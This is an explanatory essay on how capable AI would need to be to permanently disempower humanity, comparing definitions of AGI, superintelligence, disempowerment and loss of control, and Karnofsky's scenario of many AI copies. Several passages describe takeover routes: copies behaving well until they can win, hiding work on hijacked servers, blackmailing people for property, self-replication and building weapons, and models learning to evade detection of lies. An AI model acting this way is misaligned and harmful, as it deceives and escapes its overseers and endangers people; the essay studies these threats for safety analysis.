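# Whether AI needs superintelligence to disempower humanity, or only AGI

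## The question and the levels of AI it turns on

How capable would artificial intelligence (AI) have to be before it could permanently disempower humanity, if it tried? Permanent disempowerment means, roughly, that people lose for good the power to determine their own future, whether or not any survive. Early writers on this danger often assumed a superintelligence, a machine about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above dogs. Several authors have since argued that much less capable AI would be enough. The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks that AI somewhat more capable than people could be enough. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks that AI no more capable than people could be enough, provided there were a great deal of it. Whether any AI would want to try is a separate question.

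The answer determines how early the danger begins. If only a superintelligence could disempower humanity, people may have a period of living alongside AI about as capable as themselves, when they can catch it misbehaving and learn from failures they can recover from. That period shrinks or disappears if AI at or just above the human level could already do it. The answer also determines which warning signs matter. Someone who thinks it takes a superintelligence will watch for AI that improves AI at a runaway pace. Someone who thinks many copies of a human-level AI would be enough will ask how many are running, who can switch them off and whether they cooperate, and will not be much reassured by a test showing that no single copy is exceptionally capable.

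How soon AI could take over depends partly on what level of AI a takeover requires. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, put artificial general intelligence (AGI) two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. A month later Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, said that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Part of the gap may be disagreement about the pace of progress. But Mowshowitz also warns that people who quote such dates often mean different milestones, and a takeover could come before AGI only if it does not require AGI.

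### Dung's ladder

Dung sorts AI by its cognitive capacities, meaning mental competences that help an agent reach its goals, such as memory, planning, reasoning and social cognition. His lowest level is powerful AI, which outperforms humans in some fields that confer real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering, hacking or persuasion. A program that broke into computer networks better than any human team would be an example, even if it could not run a shop.

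AGI, in his usage, surpasses humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities, though not necessarily by a large margin. The physicist Anthony Aguirre describes a similar system, which he calls "full" AGI, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He asks the reader to picture the ten most competent people they know of, including executives, scientists and writers, combined into one tireless worker. In a large research hospital, such a system could read all the incoming patient data, keep up with every new medical paper, design treatments and manage the clinical trials, doing each at least as well as the hospital's top specialists.

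Superintelligence is vastly superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. Accurate examples are hard to give because humans could not understand such a system's thoughts and plans. Aguirre compares dealing with it to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation.

Every superintelligence is therefore also an AGI, and every AGI is also a powerful AI, but the reverse does not hold. Dung thinks that virtually all superintelligences, typical AGIs and many kinds of powerful AI could disempower humanity, though he leaves open which kinds of powerful AI could. The claim is far more plausible for some kinds than for others, since an AI that is superior only in persuasion looks like a much weaker threat than one that is superior in persuasion, hacking and weapons research.

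This ladder has no separate level for the human-level AI that Karnofsky's argument requires. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumes a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do, but is not drastically more intelligent than that person. The threat comes from the number of copies. Many people call such a system "AGI", which can cause confusion because Dung uses the term for a more capable system, one that beats humans at nearly everything cognitive. If Karnofsky is right, then Dung is right about AGI as well, since a better system could do the same with fewer copies. But Dung could still be right about AGI even if a huge staff of merely human-level copies would fail.

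In practice, the gap between AGI and superintelligence may be narrow. Aguirre points out that people's abilities vary so much that there is no single human level, and that AI is already far better than people at some things, such as rapid arithmetic and memory, but worse at others. Once a machine matches people at the things it does worst, it will be well ahead of them at the things it does best. An AI that is exactly human-level at everything is an idealisation, used to show how few assumptions the argument from numbers needs.

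### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each generation better able to build the next. AI can improve program code, model designs, training algorithms or even chips. It can also generate training data, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did when it reached superhuman strength by learning from its own games. Each generation is better at research than the last, but the remaining problems may also get harder. If research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, progress accelerates, and the result is known as an intelligence explosion.

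Older accounts linked recursive self-improvement to superintelligence because it explained how superintelligence could be built. Nobody knows how to build a machine vastly smarter than its builders, but on these accounts people only need to build a system good enough at AI research, and it does the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Karnofsky's summary, Bostrom's imagined system researches how to build a better AI, and that research leads to its other extraordinary abilities. It hacks software across the world, manipulates people, makes itself rich, plans better than any human and develops cheap weapons that overpower armies. Self-improvement also explains how such a system could leave its rivals and overseers behind before they react, since it can go through many generations in a short time.

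Dung notes, though, that superintelligence might arrive more slowly and continuously, without an intelligence explosion. The Russian report *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind in which recursive self-improvement is only one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The other three are larger models with more data and computing power, new technical paradigms, and the coordination of very many AI agents. And if something short of superintelligence could disempower humanity, the danger does not depend on an intelligence explosion.

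### How much of the dispute is about words

Genewein's route through many agents makes it unclear when many AGIs become a superintelligence. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* sets out three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It is especially good at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, and it need not be faster than they are.

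*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same, which would mean Dung distinguishes one level too many. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, calls an agent general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He thinks humans fail this test because no unaided human could learn to do some things that narrow programs already do, such as estimating a person's face from a recording of their speech or telling from retinal images whether someone smokes. AGI on this definition is far above the human level. He equates it with superintelligence because he says it could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. He also infers that the transition from AGI to superintelligence must be abrupt by definition.

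This argument depends mostly on a definition of AGI that few others share. A machine that can learn everything learnable is much more capable than Dung's AGI, and Yampolskiy accepts that an AGI restricted to human domains and human capacity would be human-level AI. The argument also treats what an AGI could become as what it already is. One AGI that runs at human speed on one rack of chips is neither a speed superintelligence nor a collective one. It becomes one when somebody, perhaps the AGI itself, finds it more hardware, and we can't work out from a definition how long that takes. Doing one thing that humans cannot do isn't enough for quality superintelligence either, because the program that reads retinas can already do that.

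AGI is software, so one copy can soon become very many. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimates that the hardware used to train such a system could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow responses from the physical world might hold them back. At full speed, even one million instances would match the thinking time of 10 to 100 million people.

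Writers differ on whether a large group of fast AGI copies counts as a superintelligence. Aguirre would probably say that it does, if the copies were good enough. His minimum is a large number of AGIs that are each much more capable than the top human expert, run at 100 times human speed and coordinate superbly. Karnofsky describes a group with less able members and presents it as a way for AI to win without superintelligence. Genewein thinks that more speed and more agents might suffice for some forms of superintelligence, but that scaling up does not guarantee every ability it would need. The dispute is therefore partly about the meaning of the word. One writer can say that only a superintelligence could disempower humanity, and another that a million fast AGIs could, even if both expect the same events.

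Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence is stricter than casual use of the term suggests. Such a system must vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. If companies, armies and scientific communities count as cognitive systems, a million AGIs would have to outperform them by a wide margin, and sheer numbers would not ensure that. *Что будет после AGI* reports that in early experiments, groups of AI agents did better on some tasks, but coordination losses grew as agents were added. The definition also depends on what "intelligence" means, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom uses three quite different conceptions of it in one book. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, finds it hard to separate individual from collective intelligence. In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), he suggests that humans became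 individually clever because they had to model one another to plan together.

Even if everyone reserves "superintelligence" for Dung's sense and applies it to one system at a time, there is still a factual question about whether any single system must out-think humans by a wide margin, or whether many systems that are each about as able as a person, or a little more so, could make up the difference with speed and numbers. The answer depends on what sort of task disempowering humanity is. A thousand competent engineers can design an airliner that none of them could design alone, but a thousand good chess players working together will still lose to a modern chess engine. If a takeover is mostly a matter of breaking into many networks, earning money, recruiting helpers and building weapons, it is like designing the airliner, and AGI in large numbers is a threat. If it depends on a step that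 no group of roughly human minds would ever find, or on a plan that alert opponents cannot counter, it is more like the chess game, and extra copies will not help much. Although Yampolskiy merges AGI with superintelligence, he sets the threshold for danger below both, because he thinks it is enough for an AI to be superior to humans in a few strategic domains.

AGI in Dung's sense probably does not exist yet, though human-level AI looks close. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that Claude Opus 4.5 did not meet the usual definitions of AGI. It could not run a vending machine at a profit, and AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. Models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle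 games that humans can solve completely, and 99.9% with context-management features that OpenAI designed for it. Yet ARC Prize, which runs the test, said in September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, because the games are tightly bounded, unlike the real world. Jensen Huang of Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said much the same, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. In November Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. His standard was matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, which is nearer to human-level AI than to Dung's AGI, and he still found areas where the model fell well behind people. Later that month Shane Legg, another co-founder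 of DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia, so he evidently does not think it is here yet. Whether powerful AI exists is a separate question. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. It has passed a series of independent technical checks, although the Clay Mathematics Institute has not yet recognised it. If the proof holds, AI working with a human expert has solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859, but success in one field of research is weak evidence of how well the same model would do at other work, such as running a vending machine.

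## What counts as permanent disempowerment, and as being capable of it

Any claim that AGI is or is not enough to disempower humanity depends on what the writer means by "disempower" and "could". "Disempower" may mean causing extinction or leaving people with no say in how society is run. "Could" may mean that an attempt would certainly succeed or that it might. Two people can therefore agree about exactly what an AI could do and still disagree about whether it could disempower humanity.

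### What people would have to lose

Dung considers humanity permanently disempowered when it can never again determine its own future. He thinks extinction is the most likely form, because an AI with its own goals could use the space and resources that people need, and killing people would stop them from interfering. But people could also survive in the position chimpanzees are in now, living where and how human plans allow, with almost no influence on those plans. A chimpanzee may live well in a good sanctuary, but humans still decide what happens to it.

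Dung adds that AI systems must use their power over people, so an AI that could run everyone's lives but leaves them alone has not disempowered them in his sense. Some philosophers of freedom would object that the mere ability is bad enough, since a slave with a kindly master is still a slave. If they are right, an AI disempowers humanity as soon as it is able to, and there is no separate question about what it could do if it tried. Dung's condition preserves the distinction between being able to disempower humanity and doing so.

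The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), starts from two senses of "power". Power over people is the ability to make them do what they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity to act, and money, tools and knowledge all add to it. He then distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment:

- Domination means that AI has illegitimate power over people. A basketball coach who directs a team's training with the players' consent, and for their good, has power over them but does not dominate them.
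- Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form friendships.
- Disenfranchisement means that humans as a species lose their influence over the direction of civilisation.

Humans would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gathered enormous power. They would if an AI gained illegitimate power over people, but it might gain only the power to do things. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and can do more than before, but her patients can also do more. The usual reason for expecting AI to seek power is that money, computers and technology help with almost any goal, and this is a reason to expect it to seek power to do things. Evidence that an AI could become very rich, or very good at engineering, is therefore not yet evidence that it could disempower anyone.

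Bales thinks further premises could fill the gap. An AI might want power over people to use their labour or stop them from switching it off. It would then have to be strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to still need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Force would also have to serve it better than trade, which is often not true between nations. Or it might take resources that people need, though an AI with modest goals would not need to take much. Most of these conditions concern what an AI would want, so they matter less once it is trying to disempower humanity. It would still have to turn its wealth or skill into something that people cannot resist or undo.

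Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out a six-step argument for catastrophe. In the fifth step, AI systems' efforts to gain power grow until, taken together, they permanently disempower roughly all of humanity. In the fourth, he uses a figure of more than $1 trillion in damage to illustrate what he means by AI seeking power in "high-impact" ways. He gives no figure for disempowerment, and humanity could suffer a trillion dollars in damage without losing the ability to govern itself.

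"Taken together" matters because no single AI system has to rule the world, just as no single human rules the chimpanzees. Many AI systems could compete with one another and still leave humans out, so the relevant measure is the combined capability of all the systems involved, not only that of the best one. Carlsmith also considers only disempowerment that AI imposes on people. He thinks that sharing power with AI may be right, provided people choose it knowingly. His sixth step, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, is a separate claim. Somebody who expected AI to create a splendid future could accept the fifth step and reject the sixth.

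AI Impacts, a research group that surveys machine learning researchers, has asked them how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Because the question defines severity by comparison with extinction, two researchers who expect the same future may answer differently. One who thinks a comfortable life under AI rule would be far better than extinction may leave that outcome out of the estimate, while one who cares more about self-government will include it.

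### Loss of control

Governments and companies more often write about "loss of control", a much broader term. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most writers on the subject never define control. Their own definition is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control comes in levels, so people can lose control of something minor and keep control of what matters more to them. One group can also lose control while another keeps it.

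Chin and colleagues argue that enough disruption will make people lose control, even if AI gains none. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause humanity to lose some control, and that this has long been possible. That is true on their definition, but the definition includes small and temporary losses, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether AI below superintelligence could disempower humanity permanently.

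The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is similarly broad. It describes the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be irreversible. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out that, read literally, this could cover a coding agent that wiped a company's production database against instructions. They doubt the drafters meant it to go so far, because the code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant effect on the European market.

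Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to put such events on a scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They graded these by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). They used economic cost as a proxy for both.

The lowest grade is Deviation, which covers limited harm that people can easily contain, such as the wiped database. Bounded loss of control does great damage, starting at about $1.4 billion, but people can eventually contain it. That threshold is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 American assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, and the four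 Strict ones all ended in extinction.

The scale is logarithmic and runs from $1 at zero to $550 trillion at 100. Carlsmith's $1 trillion would score about 81, well inside the Bounded range. But money is a poor measure of power, since there might be no economic loss if AI systems ran everything and kept people prosperous. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because they found it too uncertain, so their scale is of little use for outcomes where people survive but no longer decide anything.

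The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control more narrowly than the European code. Its scenarios involve one or more general-purpose AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification of incidents on this distinction. It adds that people might survive even where regaining control is impossible, but on the margins of a world they could never change. Only the impossible cases amount to permanent disempowerment, so a war that people eventually won against an AI, after terrible losses, would count only as loss of control.

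### Four cases

Applying the definitions to the same four cases makes their differences easier to see. In the first, AI kills everyone. In the second, people survive, but AI systems control where they live and what they do, and leave them too little to build decent lives. In the third, people have good homes, health and company, but AI systems make every important decision about society, and no vote or protest can change those decisions. These three outcomes are permanent. In the fourth, AI systems seize power grids and armies, but people shut them down after a year.

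| Definition | Extinction | Alive but powerless | Comfortable but without a say | A year-long loss, then reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dung: permanent disempowerment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bales: human disempowerment | Probably, as disenfranchisement | Yes, all three kinds | Yes, as disenfranchisement and perhaps domination | Yes, while it lasts |
| Carlsmith: fifth step | Yes | Yes | Yes, if AI imposed it | No |
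| AI Impacts: survey question | Yes | Probably | Depends how severe the respondent thinks it is | No |
| Stix and colleagues: degrees of lost control | Strict | Outside their study | Outside their study | Bounded, if costly enough |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*: loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, if control is out of reach or extremely costly to regain | Yes, if regaining control was extremely costly |
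| Chin and colleagues: loss of control | Yes | Yes | In part, since people still run their private lives | Yes, for that year |

The definitions differ most over cases where people live comfortably. Bales describes a milder case, in which people keep Earth and a flourishing society on it while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy. Humans then have no say in most of what civilisation becomes. He calls this disenfranchisement but leaves open whether it counts as disempowerment. It probably does not under Dung's definition, as long as people decide what happens on Earth and the AI systems cannot overrule them.

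The cases also require different things of the AI. Keeping people alive but powerless means governing them, or at least suppressing them, indefinitely, while an AI that kills everyone has to succeed only once. An AI that released pathogens that killed everyone, then stopped working because nobody was left to maintain the power grid, would have permanently disempowered humanity without governing anyone. That may require less ability than governing people indefinitely. It would be odd for an AI to want this, though, unless it did not care about its own survival or about goals that depend on it.

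The word "takeover" also fits such an event poorly. Bales uses it for AI systems that actively seize power, which excludes people using AI to seize power for themselves and decisions gradually passing to AI without anyone planning it. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, prefers to forecast self-sufficient AI, which could keep going if every human died, because she finds it too unclear what counts as a takeover.

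### What "permanent" adds

A loss of control that lasts a year is not permanent, but people living through that year could not be sure it would end. On day 200, they would be in much the same position as people who will never regain control. Both groups could only estimate how secure the AI's control is and what might weaken it.

Switching the AI off may not end the harm. Stix and colleagues divide persistence into how hard it is to prevent further harmful actions by the AI and how hard it is to interrupt the harm it has already started. An engineered pandemic could continue to spread after people had destroyed every copy of the model that started it.

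Permanence also depends on what people are able and willing to sacrifice to regain control. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has made so many back-up copies of itself that people could not remove them all without shutting down the internet or destroying every existing computer. Regaining control would then be possible in principle but extremely disruptive. Perhaps nobody would ever do it if most of the world's food supply depended on computers, or if governments could not agree to act together. Carlsmith also considers a compromise in which people share power with AI systems they cannot correct. He doubts it would be stable, since systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase their share.

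An AI might also give the power back. Bales suggests that a system could disempower people while they were useful or threatening to it, then leave them alone once it became so capable that they were neither. Carlsmith raises a related puzzle about the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An AI that ruled the world could still choose to create an excellent future, even if that was unlikely. If this possibility were enough to preserve humanity's potential, hardly anything short of extinction would destroy it. For the same reason, it makes more sense to call disempowerment permanent when people have no realistic way to end it themselves, whatever the AI might later decide.

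It is hard to say when permanent disempowerment begins. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may not be able to identify when they lost control, especially in advance. Factories, hospitals and elections might all still work normally after humans had become unable to win a conflict with the AI systems running them.

### Strong and weak capability

Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity if its attempt to do so would succeed. In the same sense, he says, Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating him at chess, even though Carlsen could choose to lose. In a weaker sense, an AI is capable if its attempt would have a non-negligible chance of success.

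Dung chooses the strong sense of "capable" because he wants to argue that AI will disempower humanity, not just that it might. His last premise, that humanity loses if a capable AI tries to disempower it, is then true almost by definition, so he mainly has to defend his first premise, that people can build such an AI. In the weak sense, the first premise is easier to accept but the last one is false, since an AI with a 5% chance of success will usually fail.

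So an AI would reach the weak threshold before the strong one. Dung finds it hard to imagine how a superintelligence could try to disempower humanity and fail, which is a claim about the strong threshold. Someone who says that AGI "could" disempower humanity may mean only that it would have a serious chance of succeeding. The two claims are compatible, and much of the apparent disagreement about AGI and superintelligence may come from people using different thresholds. The weak threshold matters more for safety, because people would not board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing. But there is no agreed number for a "non-negligible" chance, and even 0.1% may be too much for an outcome as bad as extinction.

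Repeated attempts can also make success likely for AI systems with only a weak capability. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. That chance passes 50% at 35 attempts and 90% at 114. Repetition favours the AI because a single success is permanent, however many attempts failed before it.

Real attempts would affect one another, and the 64% depends heavily on how. One effect is that defenders learn from failed attempts. Carlsmith expects that weak systems may make early, clumsy bids for power, and that people will respond with product recalls, new laws, or even worldwide bans if the failures are frightening enough. If each failure cut the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth, the total chance over 50 attempts would be about 18%. Halving it each time would keep the total just under 4%,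 however many attempts followed.

Copies of a model also share its flaws. If one copy fails because it cannot design a working weapon, another copy with the same abilities and resources will probably fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world's defences have a hole. If they do, each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and if they don't, every attempt fails. Each attempt still has a 2% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is only about 10%, because repetition doesn't help if there is no hole. In the extreme case where all the attempts succeed or fail together, making 50 attempts gives the same chance of success as making one.

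Both effects lower the total, but each has a drawback. If a shared flaw makes one copy turn on people, it may make thousands do so at the same time, leaving defenders no earlier failure to learn from. Defenders may also respond to failures in the wrong way. Carlsmith warns that developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems can also foresee which attempts people would stop, and wait. The more likely sequence is therefore a few feeble attempts by weak systems, a quiet period that looks like progress, and then a much better attempt by a strong system. A constant 2% does not describe that sequence, and the last attempt's chance of success matters far more than the number of attempts before it.

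### The same AI in different worlds

Capability in either sense depends on the opposition. Carlsmith argues that an AI system's hacking ability should be judged against the defences of its own time, which other AI systems may have helped to build, rather than by today's standards. He also notes that an AI can be much better than the best individual worker and still lose to the best human organisations with the best technology, including AI that is on their side.

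A model with the same knowledge and skills might be able to disempower humanity in one world but not in another. In the first world, robots run many factories and laboratories, armies rely on autonomous drones, and a company has given the model access to its bank accounts and a large stock of computer chips. Security is poor and nobody tracks where copies are running. The model might need to win only a few fights before people could no longer stop it. In the second world, people operate the factories and weapons, data centres check what every large program is doing, and other AI systems reliably report suspicious behaviour. The model might be caught there as soon as it tried to rent a server.

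Stix and colleagues divide such circumstances into deployment context, affordances and permissions. The context is the task and setting, such as a hospital or a military network. Affordances are the system's means of acting, such as internet access, and permissions are what people have authorised it to do with them. Stix and colleagues say a society is in a state of vulnerability when AI systems have, or could acquire, enough of these three, together with enough capability, to cause loss of control if something went wrong.

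No fixed level of intelligence is therefore enough in every world. Dung's claims about AGI and superintelligence are best understood as claims about what such systems could do in the kind of world likely to contain them. Whether an AI meets the threshold can also change over time. It may no longer do so once defences improve. A previously harmless AI may reach the threshold because people have connected it to more machinery. A sufficiently capable system could also get there by acquiring the computers and money it lacked, which makes its starting position less important, though some starting positions may still be too weak.

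### What the laboratories measure

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Chin and colleagues summarise how four of them deal with loss of control:

- Meta considers whether its staff can still understand and oversee its systems. Its examples of worrying abilities include doing AI research autonomously, recognising a test, and changing behaviour in response to monitoring.
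- Google DeepMind considers whether a misaligned model could undermine human control.
- NAVER, a South Korean company, reviews its models' capabilities when their performance has improved greatly.
- xAI measures tendencies that might make loss of control more likely, such as deception and sycophancy.

On this account, none of the four defines a level at which an AI could permanently disempower humanity. They rely on proxies, meaning abilities or habits that might contribute to disempowerment. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, comes closer to a graded threshold, with a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026). But the institute is concerned with an operator who can no longer constrain a system or return it to a safe state, and that could happen to one company while the rest of the world remained in charge.

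The companies have a good excuse, because Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities an AI would need to cause loss of control, which smaller skills make up those capabilities, or how much of each would be enough. Without that consensus, a company could write down a disempowerment threshold but would not know how to test whether an AI had reached it.

The proxies still measure different things. Tests for deception or sycophancy mostly measure what a model tends to do, while tests of whether it can recognise monitoring measure one ability it would need to disempower humanity. A model could do badly on the first kind of test and be far too weak to threaten anyone, or do well and be extremely dangerous if its goals later changed. A model could also pass every test and, without changing, cross the threshold months later if a million copies of it were by then running the factories.

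## The view that AGI in large numbers is enough

Dung's claim about AGI is part of a longer argument that AI will disempower humanity by 2100. The argument has five premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will, because companies and states compete and find it hard to agree to hold back.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned, meaning that it has goals its designers did not intend, because alignment is technically hard and many groups will be building powerful AI.
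4. If misaligned AI with this capability exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity, because doing so would help with a wide range of goals.
5. If it tries, it will succeed.

Dung invites readers to put their own probability on each of the five premises. Someone who gave each one 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true, would get about 33% for all five. The first premise covers how capable AI must be.

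### From other mammals to AGI

Humans have disempowered all other mammals, and Dung thinks this is because humans have many superior cognitive capacities. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but people decide whether its forest becomes farmland. He infers that any kind of being sufficiently superior to humans in enough of the fields that matter could normally disempower them. AGI outperforms people at virtually every cognitive task, so it looks like such a being.

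AI would also have advantages that no clever animal has. Signals move through computer chips orders of magnitude faster than through nerve cells, and chips do not tire. AI systems can exchange messages constantly and almost instantly. They can also be copied quickly, whereas a new human engineer takes about twenty years to raise and train. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company with enough hardware to train an AGI could probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies as soon as training ended.

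People may also give AI much of the access it would need. Companies have connected language models to the internet to make them more useful, and some people want to connect AI to military equipment to make it more efficient. Dung thinks that an AI with internet access could spread copies of itself so that nobody could simply turn it off, though researchers are still testing how well AI can do that. He adds that AI might speed up AI research, leading to stronger AI, but he does not think the danger depends on this, because "superintelligence is not necessary for the capacity to permanently disempower humanity."

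### Whether AGI would win or only have a chance

It seems clear to Dung that AGI could disempower humanity if it could also multiply quickly and coordinate, so he spends his replies to objections on whether people can build such AI. One objection is that a nuclear war or a similar disaster could halt technological progress. Another is that today's methods may lack some ingredient of intelligence, such as the ability to learn from little data. These are reasons to doubt that AGI will exist by 2100, but they are irrelevant to what would happen if it existed and attacked. Dung offers readers who expect AGI but doubt that it could take over only the comparison with mammals and the list of advantages.

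The comparison is much better evidence about superintelligence than about AGI. Humans reason and plan far better than gorillas, while Dung's AGI might be only slightly better than humans. His inference is safe for beings that are "sufficiently" superior, but the dispute is about how much superiority is sufficient. People also build AI, own the hardware it runs on and can read much of what it writes, whereas gorillas had no comparable advantages over humans. Even a huge cognitive lead does not always bring control. Cities have tried for centuries to get rid of rats, which survive because they hide well and breed quickly. An AI that could copy itself would share those advantages, so this example is only partly reassuring.

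The other advantages make an AGI more likely to succeed but don't guarantee it. Thinking fast helps a lot with breaking into a network, but it doesn't speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. Copies need chips to run on, and people own the chips at the start. The ability to coordinate helps only if the copies would use it against people. AI research could turn AGI into superintelligence. That is a reason to fear building AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI is enough, because a superintelligence would then be what disempowers people.

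Dung's reasons therefore support weak capability. If companies ran millions of copies of an AGI across the economy, with access to money, networks and some weapons, and the copies all tried to disempower humanity, they would have a serious chance of success. For strong capability, the AGI would have to beat humanity as reliably as Carlsen beats Dung at chess. Whether it could depends on how many copies are running, what they control and how well people can defend themselves. Dung writes that humanity's chances get worse as AI becomes more powerful, which suggests that he also sees the outcome as a matter of degree. If AGI is capable only in the weak sense, his argument shows that disempowerment is a risk but doesn't support predicting it.

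### Karnofsky's population of copies

Karnofsky is more specific about how AI could win without being smarter than its opponents. In the Cold Takes post, he assumes that AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities all work together to overthrow humanity, leaving aside whether they would, and asks what would happen next.

In Karnofsky's scenario, the company that first builds a human-level AI soon runs a huge number of copies because they are profitable. Some copies look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware, while others develop trading strategies and new technology. Their earnings pay for more hardware. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions, with its own economy at least as big as the human one. During this time the copies mostly behave well. He compares them to a population that avoids isolated, hopeless attacks on its government and rises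 up when it sees a real chance of winning.

If people found out early, they could still attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The copies would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they could safely run servers and build equipment. They might persuade, pay or blackmail people into renting property for them, so that the headquarters officially belonged to humans. They might also exploit security holes to use a company's servers for their own work while making the servers appear to be doing the company's. If AI already operated many drones and other weapons, the copies might defend a piece of territory openly or make a deal with a government. From a headquarters, they could develop biological weapons, plant back doors in mass-produced robots, and hack the computers that control other people's equipment.

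Karnofsky thinks limiting the number of copies would not remove the danger. He imagines a world where computers are plentiful but people allow only a few human-level AIs to run, which he describes with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One of the AIs could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some helpers and start earning money to rent more servers. From the outside, this might look like a small investment firm.

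He also asks the reader to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Few people would dismiss the threat just because those humans had no bodies on Earth. The comparison works for skills and numbers, but people on another planet would have their own power stations, while the AI copies would start out in human-owned buildings and depend on humans for electricity.

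In a later interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said that one could make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. He likes this version because people can accept it without agreeing about what superintelligence means or what it could do. But the AI copies he describes would be a much greater threat than the same number of average office workers. In the post, they have skills like those of unusually well-paid workers, such as scientists and quantitative traders, and in the interview they are as capable as the most capable humans.

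### How many copies there would be

Karnofsky based his numbers on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing it would take to train and run a human-level AI. The calculation is a single division:

copies = C / (c × T)

Here C is the computing used to train the model, c is the computing per second that one copy needs, and T is how long the copies run. Karnofsky set C at 10³⁰ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and c at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing C by c gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, enough to run one copy for about 300 million years or about 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, over 100 times the American armed forces with their reserves, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

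The choice of one year for T is arbitrary. If the company had trained the model in three months, its hardware could repeat that amount of computing every three months, so the company could keep about 1.2 billion copies running indefinitely.

His other two numbers both raise the estimated population. His figure for C is about ten times the central estimate in Cotra's report of what would be available in 2036, and his figure for c is about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using both central estimates gives only about 3 million copies. Karnofsky answers that using the report's central estimates throughout would give a higher number, because they also imply that training a human-level AI takes more computing and happens later. Even so, 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of what the world produced that year.

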